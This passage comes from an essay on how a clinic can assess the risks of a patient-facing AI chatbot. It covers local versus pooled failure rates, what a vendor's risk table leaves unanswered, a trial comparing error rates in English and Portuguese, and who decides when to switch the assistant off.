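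Pooling hides local faults, though. Suppose one of the 50 clinics has connected the chatbot to the wrong field in its records, and 1% of its conversations go badly wrong as a result, while the other 49 clinics have no failures. The pooled rate is then 20 failures in 100,000 conversations, or 0.02%, which is 50 times too low for the clinic with the fault.

Some local checks don't need a large sample. If a filter is supposed to block a certain message, sending that message once can show that the filter is off. A clinic can disconnect its record system on a Sunday and see whether the chatbot reports that it can't find a prescription or makes one up.

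### Dangers that travel with the model

Some dangers seem to belong to a model wherever it is used. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent can do so in a clinic or a school. Piorkowski and colleagues similarly argue that risks such as hallucination and toxic output stay with a model when its use changes, although their relevance may change. A company could therefore save money by reusing what it already knows about the model. Supporters of controls on models themselves add that measures at training and release can reduce misuse in every later application.

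It would be absurd to ask a clinic to test whether its appointment assistant could help design a pathogen. The developer and specialist evaluators are much better placed to test for such capabilities. But they would still need evidence about that particular model, because the category "weapons" applies whether or not a model can explain weapons chemistry.

Besides capability, the likelihood of harm also depends on who can reach the model and whether the filters are running, as the 133 million unfiltered exchanges illustrate. It seems sensible for organizations that deploy AI to assess the risks of their own uses and leave systemic risks to others, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends. The clinic would need the developer's results on the model's dangerous capabilities and its own evidence of how the assistant affects its patients.

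### A clinic fills in the table

Imagine that the clinic has 6,000 patients, a quarter of whom mainly speak Portuguese. It wants the assistant to answer questions about medicines and appointments, and to look up prescriptions. The vendor has sent a risk document organized by the MIT subdomains, with an entry under each. Six of them might look like this, together with what the clinic still needs to find out:

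| Category | Vendor's entry | Question for this clinic | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise of privacy | "Access controls in place" | Can one patient see another's prescriptions? | Attempts to do so on the clinic's own installation, with made-up patients |
| False or misleading information | "Tested on medical questions" | Are the doses right for the medicines this clinic prescribes? | A pharmacist's check of answers against the records |
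| Unequal performance across groups | "Supports 40 languages" | Are the Portuguese answers as accurate as the English ones? | The same questions in both languages, and a bilingual nurse to read the answers |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | "Disclaimer displayed" | Do patients with urgent symptoms still call for help? | A supervised trial, follow-up calls and complaints |
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | "Filters enabled" | Are the filters on here, and do they stay on after an update? | Daily test messages that the filters should block |
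| Lack of capability or robustness | "Highly reliable" | What does the assistant do when the record system is down? | A planned disconnection |

The vendor's document is useful because the clinic might otherwise have forgotten to ask about Portuguese. But every entry could be true even if the answer to every question in the third column were bad.

The clinic then runs a six-week trial in which nurses read each answer before the patient sees it. They find serious errors in 6 of 600 English answers and 10 of 200 Portuguese ones. The combined rate is 2%, which describes neither group well. The rate is 1% for English (95% interval about 0.4% to 2.2%) and 5% for Portuguese (95% interval about 2.4% to 9%). The trial is small but large enough to suggest that the Portuguese answers are worse.

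This evidence is much less informative about emergencies. If only four patients mentioned chest pain and the assistant told all four to call an ambulance, the clinic has learned that the assistant can do this, but not how often it would fail. The managers could also test it on 200 made-up conversations about urgent symptoms, written with the help of patients who have had them, and ask other clinics using the same version what they have recorded.

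Then somebody has to decide whether a 1% rate of serious errors is acceptable, and for which tasks. The answer depends partly on what would happen to patients without the assistant, which the clinic would also need to measure. If they would otherwise reach a nurse within minutes, 1% may be far too high. If half of them would give up on a busy phone line and guess their dose, it might be an improvement.

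The managers might reasonably let the assistant handle appointments in English on its own, still have a nurse check every answer about medicines, and hold back the Portuguese version until the vendor has fixed it. They would also need to agree in advance who can switch the assistant off and which findings would make that person do it. When the vendor replaces version 3.2, the clinic should repeat the filter tests and a sample of questions in both languages before it relies on the old results.
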